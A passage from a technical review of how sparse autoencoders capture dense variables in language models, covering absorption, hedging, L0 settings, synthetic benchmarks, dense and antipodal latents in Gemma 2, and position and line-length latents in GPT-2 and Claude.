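Other letters split more cleanly. For example, one dictionary had one latent for lowercase "l" and another for capital "L". To detect splits, the team trained a probe on the best latent for a letter, then on the best two, and so on. They counted a split whenever one more latent raised F1 by more than 0.03. For L, the second latent added about 0.08 and later ones less than 0.01 each. Splits were more common in sparser dictionaries. A clean split does little harm because two or three latents together cover the concept, whereas absorption scatters the exceptions over many word latents that can't be identified from the main latent.

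### How benchmarks measure absorption

To calculate the original absorption rate, the researchers take the words that the probe classifies correctly and find those on which all the letter's main latents, including any split ones, are inactive. For each of these words, they estimate how switching off each remaining latent would change the difference between the model's score for the correct letter and its average score for the other letters. A word counts as absorbed if one latent has a much larger effect than any other and points at least slightly along the probe's direction. The rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number that the probe classifies correctly.

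This rate rose with dictionary size and with sparsity, and varied widely between letters. Absorption also occurred in L1 and TopK SAEs that the team trained on two other small models. The measure is conservative because it does not count partial absorption or cases where several latents share the absorbed direction. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then attention has copied the letter to the position where the model answers.

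SAEBench, a widely used set of tests for SAEs, takes a different approach. As Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, explain, it measures each latent's contribution to the probe direction directly. If a latent has strength z and direction d, and the probe's direction is w, the latent supplies a share

z(d · w) / (x · w)

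of the activation x's extent along w. A latent that supplies a large enough share while the main latents fail counts as absorbing. This works at every layer and is cheaper to compute, but it no longer shows that the model uses the absorbed information. SAEBench also keeps the first-letter task, so a low absorption score is only indirect evidence about part of speech, topic or any other dense variable.

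### Hedging when there are too few latents

Absorption occurs when a dictionary has room for both features. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) studied dictionaries with too few latents, which they think is almost certainly the normal case for language models. Their simplest experiment had two features and one latent. Feature A was active on 25% of examples and feature B on 20%. When the two were independent, the latent learned A alone, and the bias learned B at a strength of 0.2, B's average.

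They then let B occur only with A, in a fifth of A's cases. The latent now contained about a quarter as much of B as of A, because including some B reduces the squared error. Ignoring the bias, the squared error along B averages 0.20 when A is active if the latent adds only A, and 0.16 if it always adds 0.2 of B as well. A stronger L1 penalty does not help, because the mixed latent fires no more often than a pure one. When A and B tended not to occur together, the latent learned a negative amount of B, and a stronger penalty again made no difference. It helped only when the features were positively correlated but B could also occur alone, since the mixed latent then fired on extra examples.

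To look for hedging in Gemma 2 2B, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to each trained SAE and continued training. If the old latents had contained parts of features that the new latents learned, the old latents should lose those parts. The team measured how far the old directions moved along the new ones, beyond what random directions would give. The effect was much larger in dictionaries with 4,096 latents or fewer, but it persisted at 65,536, the largest size they tried. Making a dictionary wider thus reduces hedging but increases absorption. Matryoshka SAEs, which nest small dictionaries inside larger ones, reduce absorption but increase hedging.

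The same reasoning predicts that if a dense variable has no latent of its own, the bias will include the variable's average value. Reconstruction then improves if each latent includes the difference between the variable's average when that latent fires and its overall average. A variable that correlates with almost everything would therefore be slightly present in nearly all the latents, while one unrelated to anything else would be absent from them. If a model represented formality this way, the latents for legal terms would contain some formality and those for slang would contain a negative amount, but no latent would represent formality itself.

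This outcome requires the dense variable to be the one that misses out, which is more plausible for weak variables than for strong ones.

### Setting L0 too low

A dictionary can have enough latents and still allow too few to be active at once. In the first experiment in *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025), five features were each active on 40% of examples, so an average of two were active per example. One feature was correlated with all the others, a small-scale version of a variable that co-occurs with everything. A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 2 recovered all five features exactly. The researchers then lowered L0 to 1.8 and started training from the correct solution, but training moved away from it. The latents for the other four features each took on a component of the shared feature, which was negative when the correlations were negative.

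A larger experiment had 50 features, with firing rates from 34.5% down to 5%, and a true L0 of 11. The SAE again recovered every feature when its L0 was correct, so a high firing rate alone did not prevent recovery. When its L0 was 5, every latent mixed features together, and the latents for the most frequent features were especially distorted. The mixed dictionary still had a lower reconstruction error (2.73) than the correct dictionary limited to the same L0 (4.88). Researchers usually compare SAEs by their reconstruction error at a given sparsity, which would lead them to reject the correct dictionary here.

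Setting L0 too high did less damage than setting it too low. Many latents were still correct at an L0 of 18. An SAE whose L0 started at 20 and gradually fell to 11 recovered the features, while one that started at 2 stayed partly wrong.

In a real model, the correct L0 is unknown. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimated it from the similarity between latents' directions, which increases when many latents contain pieces of the same features. For Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, dictionaries began to deteriorate below an L0 of about 200, and probes on a few latents also worked best around that value. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100. The estimate is rough because the similarity curve for Gemma is nearly flat over a wide range. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also suspect that a single L0 can be too low for some latents and too high for others.

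Choosing a very low L0 to keep the sparse code readable risks distorting dense features the most and mixing them into the rest of the dictionary.

### Frequent features come first

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tests SAEs on synthetic data with 3,200 features, which have random directions in only 100 dimensions. About 20 features are active at once. The SAEs had 3,200 latents and an L0 that matched the true number of active features. In one version, every feature was active on 0.625% of examples. TopK SAEs recovered 99.9% of the features, so the problem was solvable, but BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered almost none while explaining about 67% of the variance.

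The other version spread the firing rates evenly on a logarithmic scale from about 0.0003% to 6.3%. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, while the other three recovered only 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most frequent.

Those low percentages are less surprising if we count firings instead of features. At these firing rates, the most frequent 9% of features account for about 59% of all firings, and the most frequent 43% account for almost 99%. An SAE can therefore reconstruct most of the data without learning most of the features.

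The SAEs in this test missed the rare features, which counts against the simple claim that SAEs miss frequent ones. But the test does not settle what happens to dense features, because no feature was active on more than about 6.3% of examples, below the usual 10% threshold for density. The features were also independent, so the test had none of the hierarchies and correlations that cause absorption and hedging.

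### Random dictionaries on a real model

The same paper asks whether the usual tests on real models can tell a good dictionary from a poor one. The researchers trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. For comparison, they trained versions whose decoder directions stayed fixed at random values, and others whose directions could move only slightly from a random start, keeping a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with it. In 2,304 dimensions, the chance that any of these restricted directions could reach a given feature is practically zero. The scores for BatchTopK, with an L0 of 160, were:

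| Measure | Fully trained | Near random start | Fixed at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 |
| Probing accuracy, best latent | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Probing accuracy, best five latents | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Causal editing of facts | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 |

Automated interpretability scores were also close, at 0.90 for the trained SAE and 0.88 for the one near its random start. Full training does help, but the gaps are surprisingly small. Across two models and three layers, trained SAEs explained significantly more variance than restricted ones in all 30 comparisons, and did significantly better on single-latent probing in 21 and on editing in 20.

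The probing tasks include identifying a text's language, sentiment and news topic, which can stay the same for many tokens. A random dictionary has so many latents that some will correlate with these labels by chance, so a moderately good score doesn't show that an SAE has learned a latent for topic.

### A larger benchmark with dense features

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built *SynthSAEBench*, a benchmark that does include dense features. Its 16,384 features share 768 dimensions and have firing rates of up to 40%. Many belong to hierarchies, and many are correlated. They recommend testing SAEs with only 4,096 latents, because real SAEs probably also have fewer latents than their models have features.

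The best design, a Matryoshka SAE, reached an average F1 of about 0.88 for detecting features. Linear probes trained with the true labels averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most frequent features. A simple linear readout could therefore recover information that the SAEs missed, even though every feature had a single direction. Stronger correlations between features improved reconstruction but slightly worsened detection, as expected from hedging.

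SAEs again seem to miss rare features. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) trained 35 SAEs of this size on the same data, and assumes that they learn roughly the 4,096 most frequent features.

These averages are not very informative about dense features, however. The benchmark's firing rates fall with the square root of a feature's rank, so only about 15 features should be active on more than 10% of examples. The average covers 4,096 latents, so an SAE could fail on all 15 of these features and lose less than 0.004 in F1.

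The ranking of designs also depends on the training setup. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* used its own setup on this benchmark and found that TopK recovered features best and Matryoshka SAEs worst, although it used a different measure of recovery.

### Dense latents without dense features

*A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (Plascencia, 2026) reports an experiment with an outcome other than absorption or recovery. The experiment used 256 features in 64 dimensions, each active on about 3% of examples. In some versions, half or more of the features belonged to nested pairs, in which one feature occurred only with the other and was active on just 0.1% of examples. Theory predicts that the best possible code merges such pairs, at least when there are only two features.

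None of 200 SAEs with an L1 penalty recovered the full set of features, and none merged a pair by the study's criterion. The SAEs reconstructed the data almost perfectly, but most of their latents didn't resemble any single feature. Doubling the training time made almost no difference in the setting with the best results. Another 3,300 SAEs, trained on small batches as is more usual, also never recovered all the features or merged a pair. Calculations of the optimal code can therefore predict poorly what SAEs learn in training.

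The latents were active on between 23% and 48% of examples on average, although no true feature was active on more than about 3%. Dense latents can therefore arise from entirely sparse features, so their presence alone does not prove that a model has dense directions. Other evidence, such as a link to a known variable, is needed to distinguish latents that reflect dense directions from those that arise from sparse features. However, Plascencia counted even minute activations as active and used a basic SAE without the later improvements that control sparsity more directly.

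### What artificial data leave out

By the 10% threshold, four of these six studies include dense features, but none goes above 40%:

| Study | True features | Dimensions | Highest firing rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chanin and colleagues on absorption | 4 or 12 | 50 | 40% |
| Chanin and colleagues on hedging | 2 or 4 | 50 | 25% |
| Chanin and Garriga-Alonso on L0 | 5 or 50 | 20 or 100 | 40% |
| *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* | 3,200 | 100 | 6.3% |
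| Chanin and Garriga-Alonso on SynthSAEBench | 16,384 | 768 | 40% |
| Plascencia | 256 | 64 | 3.1% |

The experiments therefore do not cover variables that are true on 90% or 99% of tokens, where the bias should take over representing them. They also give every feature a positive strength, so they cannot show whether a signed quantity produces an antipodal pair. Each example is an independent draw with no text or order, so the data contain nothing like a persona that lasts for 3,000 tokens.

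Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also acknowledge that real models may not represent every concept along a single direction, and that nobody knows how many features a real model has or how strongly those features correlate. They regard their benchmark as a minimum test, because a design that fails when its assumptions hold is unlikely to work on a real model. By this argument, failing the benchmark is more informative than passing it. TopK recovered equally frequent features almost perfectly, for example, but on Gemma, TopK SAEs with random components remained competitive with trained ones.

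Exact recovery of 50 features but incomplete recovery of 256 suggests that failures can also be specific to a setup. Some of the gaps would be easy to close, because the SynthSAEBench software lets users change any part of the data. For example, a researcher could add a feature that is active on 95% of examples and see whether it ends up in a latent, in the bias or in the reconstruction error.

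## Inspection of trained dictionaries: position, part of speech and other dense latents

Researchers can see what happens to dense variables in a real language model by taking the latents that fire most often in a trained dictionary and testing what they track. Sun and colleagues did this for every layer of Gemma 2 2B, mostly with Gemma Scope dictionaries of about 16,000 latents each. Their work and studies of GPT-2 and Claude show that latents do capture several dense variables, though sometimes in a form that is easy to overlook.

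### Removing the dense directions and training again

Sun and colleagues tested whether dense latents in Gemma are an accident of training, as they were in Plascencia's synthetic experiment, where every true feature was rare. They trained a TopK SAE on the last layer's activations, removed the subspace spanned by its dense latents from every activation, and trained a second SAE on what remained. The second SAE learned almost no dense latents. A third SAE, trained after removing the subspace spanned by an equal number of non-dense latents instead, still learned many. The pattern was the same with 16,384 and 32,768 latents. The number of dense latents leveled off within roughly the first 100,000 steps, and longer training did not remove them.

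If training produced dense latents from any data, the second SAE should have had them too, so something in those particular directions of the residual stream must cause them. The test does not identify the cause, which could be a few variables that are always on or many sparse features sharing the same few directions. Sun and colleagues suspect that some dense latents are noisy mixtures of such sparse features. The control also matched the number of latents but not the variance they carry. Deleting a sparse part of the activations with equal variance would show whether density or variance makes the difference.

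The workshop paper *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* reports that SAEs trained from different random seeds found nearly the same dense subspace, but different individual latents within it. This fits the earlier calculation, in which the loss did not determine how much of an always-on variable another latent should contain. If two variables are both on for nearly every token, the data determine the plane they span but hardly constrain their individual directions within it.

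*Dataset Sensitivity in Feature Matching*, a LessWrong post, cites a finding by Paulo and Belrose that the latents an SAE learns from a given layer can vary significantly with the seed. This instability is not limited to dense variables, but it matters when labeling dense latents, because a dense latent that no label fits may be an arbitrary mixture of two variables that would each be easy to label.

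### Latents in opposite pairs

Sun and colleagues measured how close each latent comes to having an exact opposite. Each latent i has an encoder direction eᵢ, which determines when it fires, and a decoder direction dᵢ. Its antipodality score is

sᵢ = max over j ≠ i of cos(eᵢ, eⱼ) · cos(dᵢ, dⱼ)

If another latent is opposite in both respects, both cosines are close to −1 and the score is close to 1. Two near-copies of one latent would also score close to 1, but a separate check showed that the high scores came from opposites. Most latents that fire on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9. The score rose with density both in the TopK SAEs the team trained on GPT-2 and Gemma 2 and in the Gemma Scope dictionaries.

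Gao and colleagues had already noticed pairs of opposite latents in GPT-2 small in 2024, and thought they were a training failure. The third-densest latent in their dictionaries, active on about 30% of tokens, marks the first token of the text. Its value is typically between 14.6 and 14.8 on that token, and far smaller on others, with no visible pattern. Another latent, active on about 20% of tokens, fires most strongly on repetitive text such as lists of dates or the moves of a chess game. Both latents always seemed to have an opposite, and the less dense member of each pair always looked uninterpretable. Gao and colleagues conjectured that it only cancels spurious activations of the denser one.

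A later proof suggests that pairs of opposite latents can be the best solution rather than a failure. In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, Dorrell (2026) considers activations that vary along a single line and an SAE with an L1 penalty. Dorrell shows that two opposite latents are always enough, even if the data include a distant cluster of very high values. When the penalty is small, the best bias is the median of the data. If the variable sits at its lowest value on more than half of tokens, the median equals that value, all other values lie above it, and one latent can cover them. Otherwise, values lie on both sides of the median, so the SAE needs a pair, and neither latent fires on more than half of tokens. Sun and colleagues likewise describe dense latents as firing on 10–50% of tokens.

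For values spread evenly over a range, a pair of latents incurs half the L1 penalty of one latent with a well-placed bias, because the average distance to the middle of the range is a quarter of its width, while the average distance to one end is half. Under an L0 penalty, the pair has no advantage. Sun and colleagues found pairs in SAEs that used TopK or an L0 penalty, so Dorrell's proof does not strictly cover them. It does show that a signed quantity can have two latents without a training failure. The explanation from Gao and colleagues may still be right for the first-token latent, which has one huge value at one position and apparent interference everywhere else.

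The positive and negative sides of a latent need not have opposite meanings. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes an SAE that, like the one from Nelson and colleagues, allows negative latents. Some of its latents used both signs and others only one. The paper warns against taking its examples as evidence that two-sided latents generally encode opposite concepts.

### What the dense latents in Gemma 2 track

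Sun and colleagues sorted dense latents into six classes, each with an automatic test:

| Class | What the test measures | Cutoff | Where the class appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Rank correlation with distance from the last full stop, the last line break or the start of the text | Above 0.4, positive or negative | Sentence and paragraph: mostly before layer 10. Whole text: all depths |
| Meaningful word | How well "is a content word" predicts firing (AUC) | Above 0.75 | Early layers |
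| Context-binding | Share of steering-induced changes that go the intended way | Above 0.75 | Middle layers |
| Nullspace | Share of the encoder direction that lies where it barely affects the output scores | Above 0.2 | Last layers |
| Alphabet | Share of the 100 most promoted or most suppressed tokens that start with one character | At least 90% | Last layer |
| Principal component | Cosine similarity with the first principal component | Above 0.75 | Various layers |

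The cutoffs are judgment calls, and a few latents pass two tests. The team assigned each of these to the class whose test it trusted more.

**Position.** The team took 5,000 texts of 1,024 tokens, measured how far each activation extends along each dense latent's direction, and computed the rank correlation between that extent and each of the three distances. Rank correlation is 1 if one quantity always rises as the other rises and −1 if it always falls, even if the relationship isn't linear. For each distance, a small group of latents had correlations well separated from the rest.

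The full stops and line breaks are only proxies for sentence and paragraph boundaries. One paragraph latent at layer 5 did not change when the researchers inserted extra line breaks for formatting, which suggests that its direction tracks real paragraph boundaries. Sentence and paragraph latents are hard to tell apart, partly because line breaks often follow full stops. Sun and colleagues add that a dense latent may mix the two variables, since the training objective does little to separate them.

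**Part of speech.** This test used 10,000 sentences from the Brown Corpus, a collection of American English in which every word has a part-of-speech tag. It measured how well each tag predicts whether a latent fires. Since the tag and the firing are both yes/no values, the AUC is the average of the share of firing tokens that have the tag and the share of non-firing tokens that lack it. A tag unrelated to the latent scores 0.5.

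Tags such as "verb" predicted dense latents poorly. The best predictors were "noun or proper noun" and a broader group called "meaningful words" (nouns, proper nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs). The broader group reached an AUC of about 0.8 for many dense latents in early layers, while groups of function words, such as articles and prepositions, did worse. In one opposite pair at layer 2, one latent fires on words that carry much of the meaning, and the other fires on proper nouns and on words like "the" and "in". Because an AUC of 0.8 is an imperfect fit, "meaningful word" is only an approximate label.

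The dense latents therefore preserve a coarse distinction rather than finer grammatical categories. The dictionary may still contain the finer categories, because the comparison covered only dense latents. A latent that fired on half of all verbs could easily fire on fewer than 10% of tokens and be excluded. The result is compatible with the earlier argument that part of speech should split among latents for individual words, with the broad distinction as an exception.

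### Latents whose topic changes with the text

Some dense latents in the middle layers fire on long unbroken stretches of text. Each seems to track a specific topic within a document, but the topic differs between documents. In one text, a latent at layer 12 fired on facts about a casino, while the latent with the opposite direction fired on the search for a buyer. In another, the same two latents fired on healthcare and on a press conference. Sun and colleagues call them context-binding latents and suggest that the direction may work like a register that stores whichever idea is currently active.

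To test this, they gave Gemma at least 400 tokens of a document and let it continue. They also generated continuations after removing the component of the last token's activation along the pair's line and adding back one of the two directions at twice the latent's strength in that document. Gemini 2.5 Flash then judged whether each continuation was more like the passages on which one latent had fired or those on which the other had. When steering changed the verdict, the change was in the steered direction 81.5% of the time for one pair at layer 13 and 76.5% of the time for another at layer 12.

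For the 11 best pairs, the judge found 2–5% of cases unclear when the example passages came from the same document, and 53–80% when they came from other documents. This is good evidence against a fixed topic that is obvious to a reader, since such a topic should be just as visible in passages from other documents.

It is weaker evidence for a register. A continuation usually resembles its own document more than an unrelated one, so almost any direction might give a higher rate of unclear verdicts across documents. Running the same test on sparse latents with well-understood meanings would show how large this effect is. The latents might also represent an abstract property that looks different in each text. When the team asked Gemini to explain the layer-12 latent from passages in a single document, its answers were specific, such as mentions of the rock band Greta Van Fleet. When the passages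 came from different documents, its answers were vague, such as lists of related items. Sun and colleagues point out that explanations of any latent can fit one document too closely.

If the register interpretation is right, an SAE can capture topic without a latent for any particular topic. Someone looking for a healthcare latent would dismiss the layer-12 latent after seeing the casino text.

### Latents that shape the output

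In the last layers, many dense latents relate more to the model's prediction than to the text it has read. At layer 25, 114 latents promote or suppress tokens that share a first character, and 21 of them are dense, making up a fifth of the layer's dense latents. Unlike the first-letter latents that Chanin and colleagues studied, these latents concern the next token rather than the current one. One dense latent affects tokens starting with "c" and is active on 14% of tokens, while a sparse latent for tokens starting with "cu" is active on only 0.6%. The broad latent thus coexists with narrower ones, though Sun and colleagues did not test whether the narrower ones absorb some of its cases.

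The nullspace latents involve a less direct mechanism. The unembedding matrix converts the final activation into a score for each token in the vocabulary. Some directions barely change any score, even though activations have large components along them. At layer 25, only 0.4% of latents have more than a fifth of their encoder direction in the ten directions that affect the scores least. Three quarters of these latents are dense, and they make up 40% of all the dense latents in that dictionary.

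A direction with no direct effect on the scores can still change how confident the model is. Before the unembedding, the model divides the activation by a measure of its overall size, so a larger component in such a direction shrinks everything else. This moves the scores closer together and spreads the prediction over more tokens. Entropy measures this spread. For one pair of opposite latents, the combined activation correlated strongly with entropy. Removing the information along the pair's direction lowered entropy, but much less when the researchers held the divisor fixed. Other nullspace latents had little effect, and their role is unclear.

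Nullspace latents are hard to explain from the texts on which they fire. Smith and colleagues used explanations based on such texts and found that frequent latents are generally less interpretable than rare ones. The method could account for part of that gap, since a latent that adjusts confidence or prepares the next letter may fire on texts with no recognisable pattern.

The first principal component explains few dense latents. *Antipodal Pairing and Mechanistic Signals in Dense SAE Latents* (Stolfo et al., 2025) reported that dense latents align with the directions of greatest variance. In the fuller study, Sun and colleagues found that one opposite pair reconstructs most of the first component, but that the other dense latents have little of their length in even the first five components. Changing L0 or the dictionary size neither removed such pairs nor added many more. However, Gao and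 colleagues tried extreme settings on GPT-2, with 512 latents active at once in a 768-dimensional model. Those dictionaries had many dense latents and may have been approximating principal components, and their latents were noticeably harder to interpret.

### How much remains unexplained

Together, the six classes cover less than half of the dense latents in Gemma 2 2B. Sun and colleagues do not claim that the rest are meaningful. They also warn that the latents may span the model's true dense variables without aligning with them, in which case even a perfect test for a single variable would fail on every latent. Most of the interpretation is based on one model, with one dictionary size and one sparsity level per layer.

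Some regularities hold across the unexplained latents too. The share of latents that are dense is nearly constant from layer 5 to layer 23 and rises in the last two layers. Dense latents in layers 0–4 share one subspace, those in layers 10–22 share another, and those in the last few layers differ from both. Random sets of sparse latents showed no such overlap between layers. A residual stream that carries a few variables forward for many layers would produce this pattern.

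Some dense latents are also nearly parallel to the SAE's bias. This is expected if the bias stores a variable's usual value and latents encode departures from it, as in the earlier calculation for yes/no variables. However, the published comparison uses the absolute value of the similarity, so it does not distinguish latents that cancel part of the bias from latents that add to it.

### The densest latents in a transcoder

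Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) lists the ten densest latents in a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million latents. The interpretability team found plausible explanations for six. Many relate to tokenization or grammar. One fires on content words, others fire on line breaks and commas, one fires on tokens that are unlikely to end a sentence, and another fires on tokens that could end a sentence or clause. The team asked readers to treat these findings as informal, like remarks at a lab meeting.

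The content-word latent is the densest of the ten, and it resembles the early-layer latents in Gemma. Because it appears in a different model with a different kind of dictionary, the Gemma result is less likely to be a quirk of one set of SAEs. The existence of such dense latents was also surprising, because with 30 million latents available, the team might have expected each dense one to split into many sparser ones. Since they did not split, the team suspected that all ten have some interpretable role.

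The latents showed no sign of forming opposite pairs. Those for content words, line breaks and commas had similarities of about 0.5 with one another. The two latents for likely and unlikely sentence endings are the closest to opposites in meaning, but their similarity was only −0.14. Anthropic sees no reason to expect opposite pairs in a transcoder. Two opposite latents in an SAE describe a position along one line of the activation space. A transcoder's latents describe what an MLP adds to the residual stream, and a model's state can move along a line without the model having two computations with exactly opposite effects. Looking for antipodal pairs is therefore a poor general test for dense variables, however well it works for SAEs.

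### Position as a family of latents

The position latents in Gemma change steadily with distance, but position can also be spread across many latents that each cover a short range. *Understanding Positional Features in Layer 0 SAEs* (Chughtai and Lau, 2024) examines an SAE for GPT-2 small at the point where text enters the model. Each activation there is the sum of a token vector and a position vector, so Chughtai and Lau could feed the SAE every combination and see whether the token or the position determines when a latent fires.

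Of 24,576 latents, only about 50 responded to position, and almost none responded to both position and the token. This supports the argument that a dictionary should not split position among word latents, at least where position and token information are simply added together. Attention mixes position with meaning in later layers, so Chughtai and Lau expect a less clean separation there.

Each of the first few positions had its own latent, sometimes several. Later positions shared latents, each covering a range of positions. Neighbouring positions have very similar vectors, so a separate latent for each would bring little benefit. Before the ReLU, a latent's value rises and falls with position roughly like a sine wave, but only one peak in the SAE's 128-token range is above zero.

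None of these latents has to be dense. A latent that covers 10 of the 128 positions fires on about 8% of tokens, which is below the usual threshold, although the family as a whole covers every token. A search limited to dense latents would miss such a latent. The rank correlation that Sun and colleagues used might also miss it, because a latent that responds only in the middle of the position range has a correlation with position of about zero.

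The position vectors lie along a curve. Chughtai and Lau note that explaining each latent separately loses this geometry, even when the explanations are accurate. A researcher could therefore know the range of positions each latent covers and still not know how position is represented.

The dictionary's reconstruction error also rises sharply on tokens beyond position 128, the end of the range it was trained on. Position latents fire there as if the tokens came much earlier, and word latents become unreliable too. For example, a latent for arrows such as "->" fired on the token "leep" late in the text. GPT-2 learns a separate vector for every position, which makes this problem worse. SAEs for Pythia, which encodes position by rotation, do not seem to have it.

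### How Claude counts the characters in a line

The most detailed study of such a family is *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2025), in which Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku tracks line length. Some text has a line break every 80 characters or so, and to predict these breaks, a model has to detect when a line is nearly full. They rewrapped ordinary prose to widths from 15 to 150 characters, and by the third line Claude predicted the breaks well at every width.

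Their dictionary was a crosscoder with 10 million latents. A crosscoder is a relative of the SAE that describes several layers with one code. For each latent, they computed the average activation at each character count. Ten latents had averages that rose and fell smoothly with the count. For example, one fired between about 35 and 55 characters, and another between about 45 and 65. Two or three of the ten were active at a time, and those for higher counts covered wider ranges.

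Averaging the activations for each character count from 1 to 150 gives points along a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of their variance. The ten latents lie at points along this curve. Combining the neighbouring latents that are active reproduces the curve closely, with slight kinks near the latents' own directions. The dictionary therefore splits a single quantity, character count, across ten latents.

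A curve can store 150 counts in vectors of similar length. On a straight line, either the vector for 150 would have to be very long, or neighbouring counts would be too close to tell apart. The curve also makes it easy to compare the count with the width of the line of text. Certain attention heads rotate one curve so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width, which makes the match strongest just before the line is full. Several heads with different offsets together estimate how many characters remain.

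Interventions confirmed that Claude uses this representation. When Gurnee and colleagues deleted the subspace, predictions became much worse only where the next token was a line break. In one prompt where the line had reached 42 characters, replacing the six-dimensional part of the activation with the average for a different character count changed whether Claude broke the line.

The ten latents gave a correct but needlessly complicated description. Gurnee and colleagues call this a complexity tax, meaning that a reader has to follow many latents and their interactions when a single curve and a rotation would do. Dictionaries of different sizes divided the curve into similar ranges, so larger dictionaries did not keep cutting it more finely. Some splitting did occur. For example, three latents covered roughly the range from 20 to 45 characters; one fired at all line widths, one preferred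 wide lines, and one preferred tokens near the end of the line.

It is unclear how common this arrangement is. Bassi and Tomar, in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, studied bracket depth, indentation, position in a table and the size of numbers in two Gemma 2 models and Qwen3-4B. They found curves covered by families of latents only where the model can compute the variable from the token itself. Variables that depend on other tokens or on meaning had higher-dimensional or incoherent representations. That rule does not fit Claude 3.5 Haiku well, because a character count depends on every token since the last line break.

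Automatic labelling can miss these families even when they exist. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, which repeats the line-length experiments on open models, finds latents that peak at particular positions and exposes failures in the descriptions that a language model wrote for them. Similarly, Gurnee and colleagues saw dozens of latents that vaguely concerned line breaks, and could tell them apart only on text with controlled line widths.

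### Looking for a variable that has no latent

These studies show that sparse dictionaries can capture at least some dense concepts. They found latents for position in GPT-2 and Gemma 2, for character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku, and for the distinction between content and function words in at least two models. A single well-tested latent is enough to show that a dictionary has captured some of a variable.

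A failed search is much harder to interpret. The variable might be represented by a family of sparse latents, or by a mixture that no single label fits. The result also depends on the choice of text. Dorrell took an SAE trained on English web pages and ran it on French Wikipedia, where a sparse latent for French loan words fired widely. On code, a latent for stray spaces in prose became a latent for indentation. A researcher who labelled these latents using the training text would be wrong about both their meaning and their density on the new text.

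The variable might also really be absent from the dictionary. Dorrell's analysis gives some idea of how large such a variable could be. If an SAE minimizes squared error plus 2λ times the summed strengths of its latents, adding a latent can lower the loss whenever the error vector on some token is longer than λ. An ideal dictionary with latents to spare would therefore leave no errors longer than λ, so it could miss a variable only if that variable's contribution was weak. Real dictionaries have a limited number of latents and are imperfectly trained, so they can miss larger variables.

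Inspecting latents alone cannot detect such a loss, because the missing part lies in the reconstruction error. Gurnee and colleagues came closest to checking for one. They knew the true character count of every token, so they could compare the curve rebuilt from ten latents with the curve in the original activations. But they compared averages over many tokens, which can agree closely even if the dictionary loses information about the count on individual tokens.

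The researchers did not know at the start that they should measure character count. They first tried to understand line breaking with probes and interventions alone and made little progress, partly because they trained probes for quantities that Claude does not represent cleanly. The latents showed that current position and line width were separate variables, and that line width was represented at the line breaks. Inspecting the sparse dictionary thus revealed character count, a dense variable, even though the dictionary split it across several latents.

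## Removing or separating the dense part of the activations

Besides inspecting latents, researchers can divide the activations into a dense part and a sparse part and measure what depends on each. Sun and colleagues removed the subspace of the dense latents and trained a new SAE on the rest. Other researchers have analyzed the SAE's reconstruction error, given the SAE a separate channel for dense content, or removed the direction with the most variance.

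### How much of the error is linear

In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark tested whether an activation predicts the error an SAE will make on it. They ran two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B on 300 texts, recorded the errors of more than 300 public SAEs, and fitted a linear map from activation to error for each SAE. On new tokens, the maps explained 15% to 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the SAE. The reconstructions were about 10% too short, but correcting their length would remove only part of the predictable error, because the predicted error pointed in a clearly different direction from the activation.

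A variable missing from the dictionary would produce error that is a linear function of the activation. Suppose the model represents a variable along a direction u that is perpendicular to everything in the dictionary. The error then contains the variable's full value along u, and a linear map can recover it exactly by projecting the activation onto u. If the dictionary captures a variable imperfectly, the error can be mostly nonlinear. In the earlier bell-curve example, two opposite latents lost only the values between −0.71 and 0.71, and a linear function of the variable explains 8% of that error.

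Engels and colleagues conclude that SAEs mostly fail to learn some large linear subspaces. These could hold a few dense variables or thousands of rare features, since a linear map recovers both equally well. Most of the evidence favors rare features. The linear share of the error was smaller in wider dictionaries, as expected if the extra latents learn features that narrower dictionaries missed. New SAEs trained on the linear part of the error also reconstructed their inputs better than those trained on the nonlinear part, and had latents that were about five percentage points more interpretable.

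A linear function of the activation explained 70–95% of the variance in the error's squared length. If the error is a sum of yes/no features with perpendicular directions u₁, u₂, … and strengths s₁, s₂, …, its squared length is the sum of sᵢ² over the features that are present. This equals the dot product of the error with s₁u₁ + s₂u₂ + ⋯, so it is a linear function of the error. For a quantity that is positive as often as negative, the squared length is the same at v and −v, so no linear function of v can predict it. Signed dense quantities are therefore unlikely to make up most of the error, although this result doesn't rule out dense yes/no variables.

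Wider dictionaries may still leave a dense part of the activations unexplained. Engels and colleagues found that at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, with about 60 active latents, the total error fell as dictionaries grew wider, while the nonlinear part stayed roughly constant. A curve fitted to the total error levels off above the nonlinear part, which implies that some linear error would persist at any width. Gao and colleagues had speculated that a similar floor in their own SAEs came from denser structure in the activations. But the size of this remainder depends on extrapolating the curve, and Engels and colleagues left out the first 200 tokens of every text, so their estimate excludes anything specific to the start of a text.

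Both parts of the error affect the model's predictions roughly in proportion to their size. Engels and colleagues suggested that future SAEs might include low-rank dense side channels to capture subspaces that are hard to represent sparsely.

### A dense channel beside the SAE

Deng and colleagues built such a channel at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. They added a linear map of rank 24 in parallel with a standard SAE, so the reconstruction has the form

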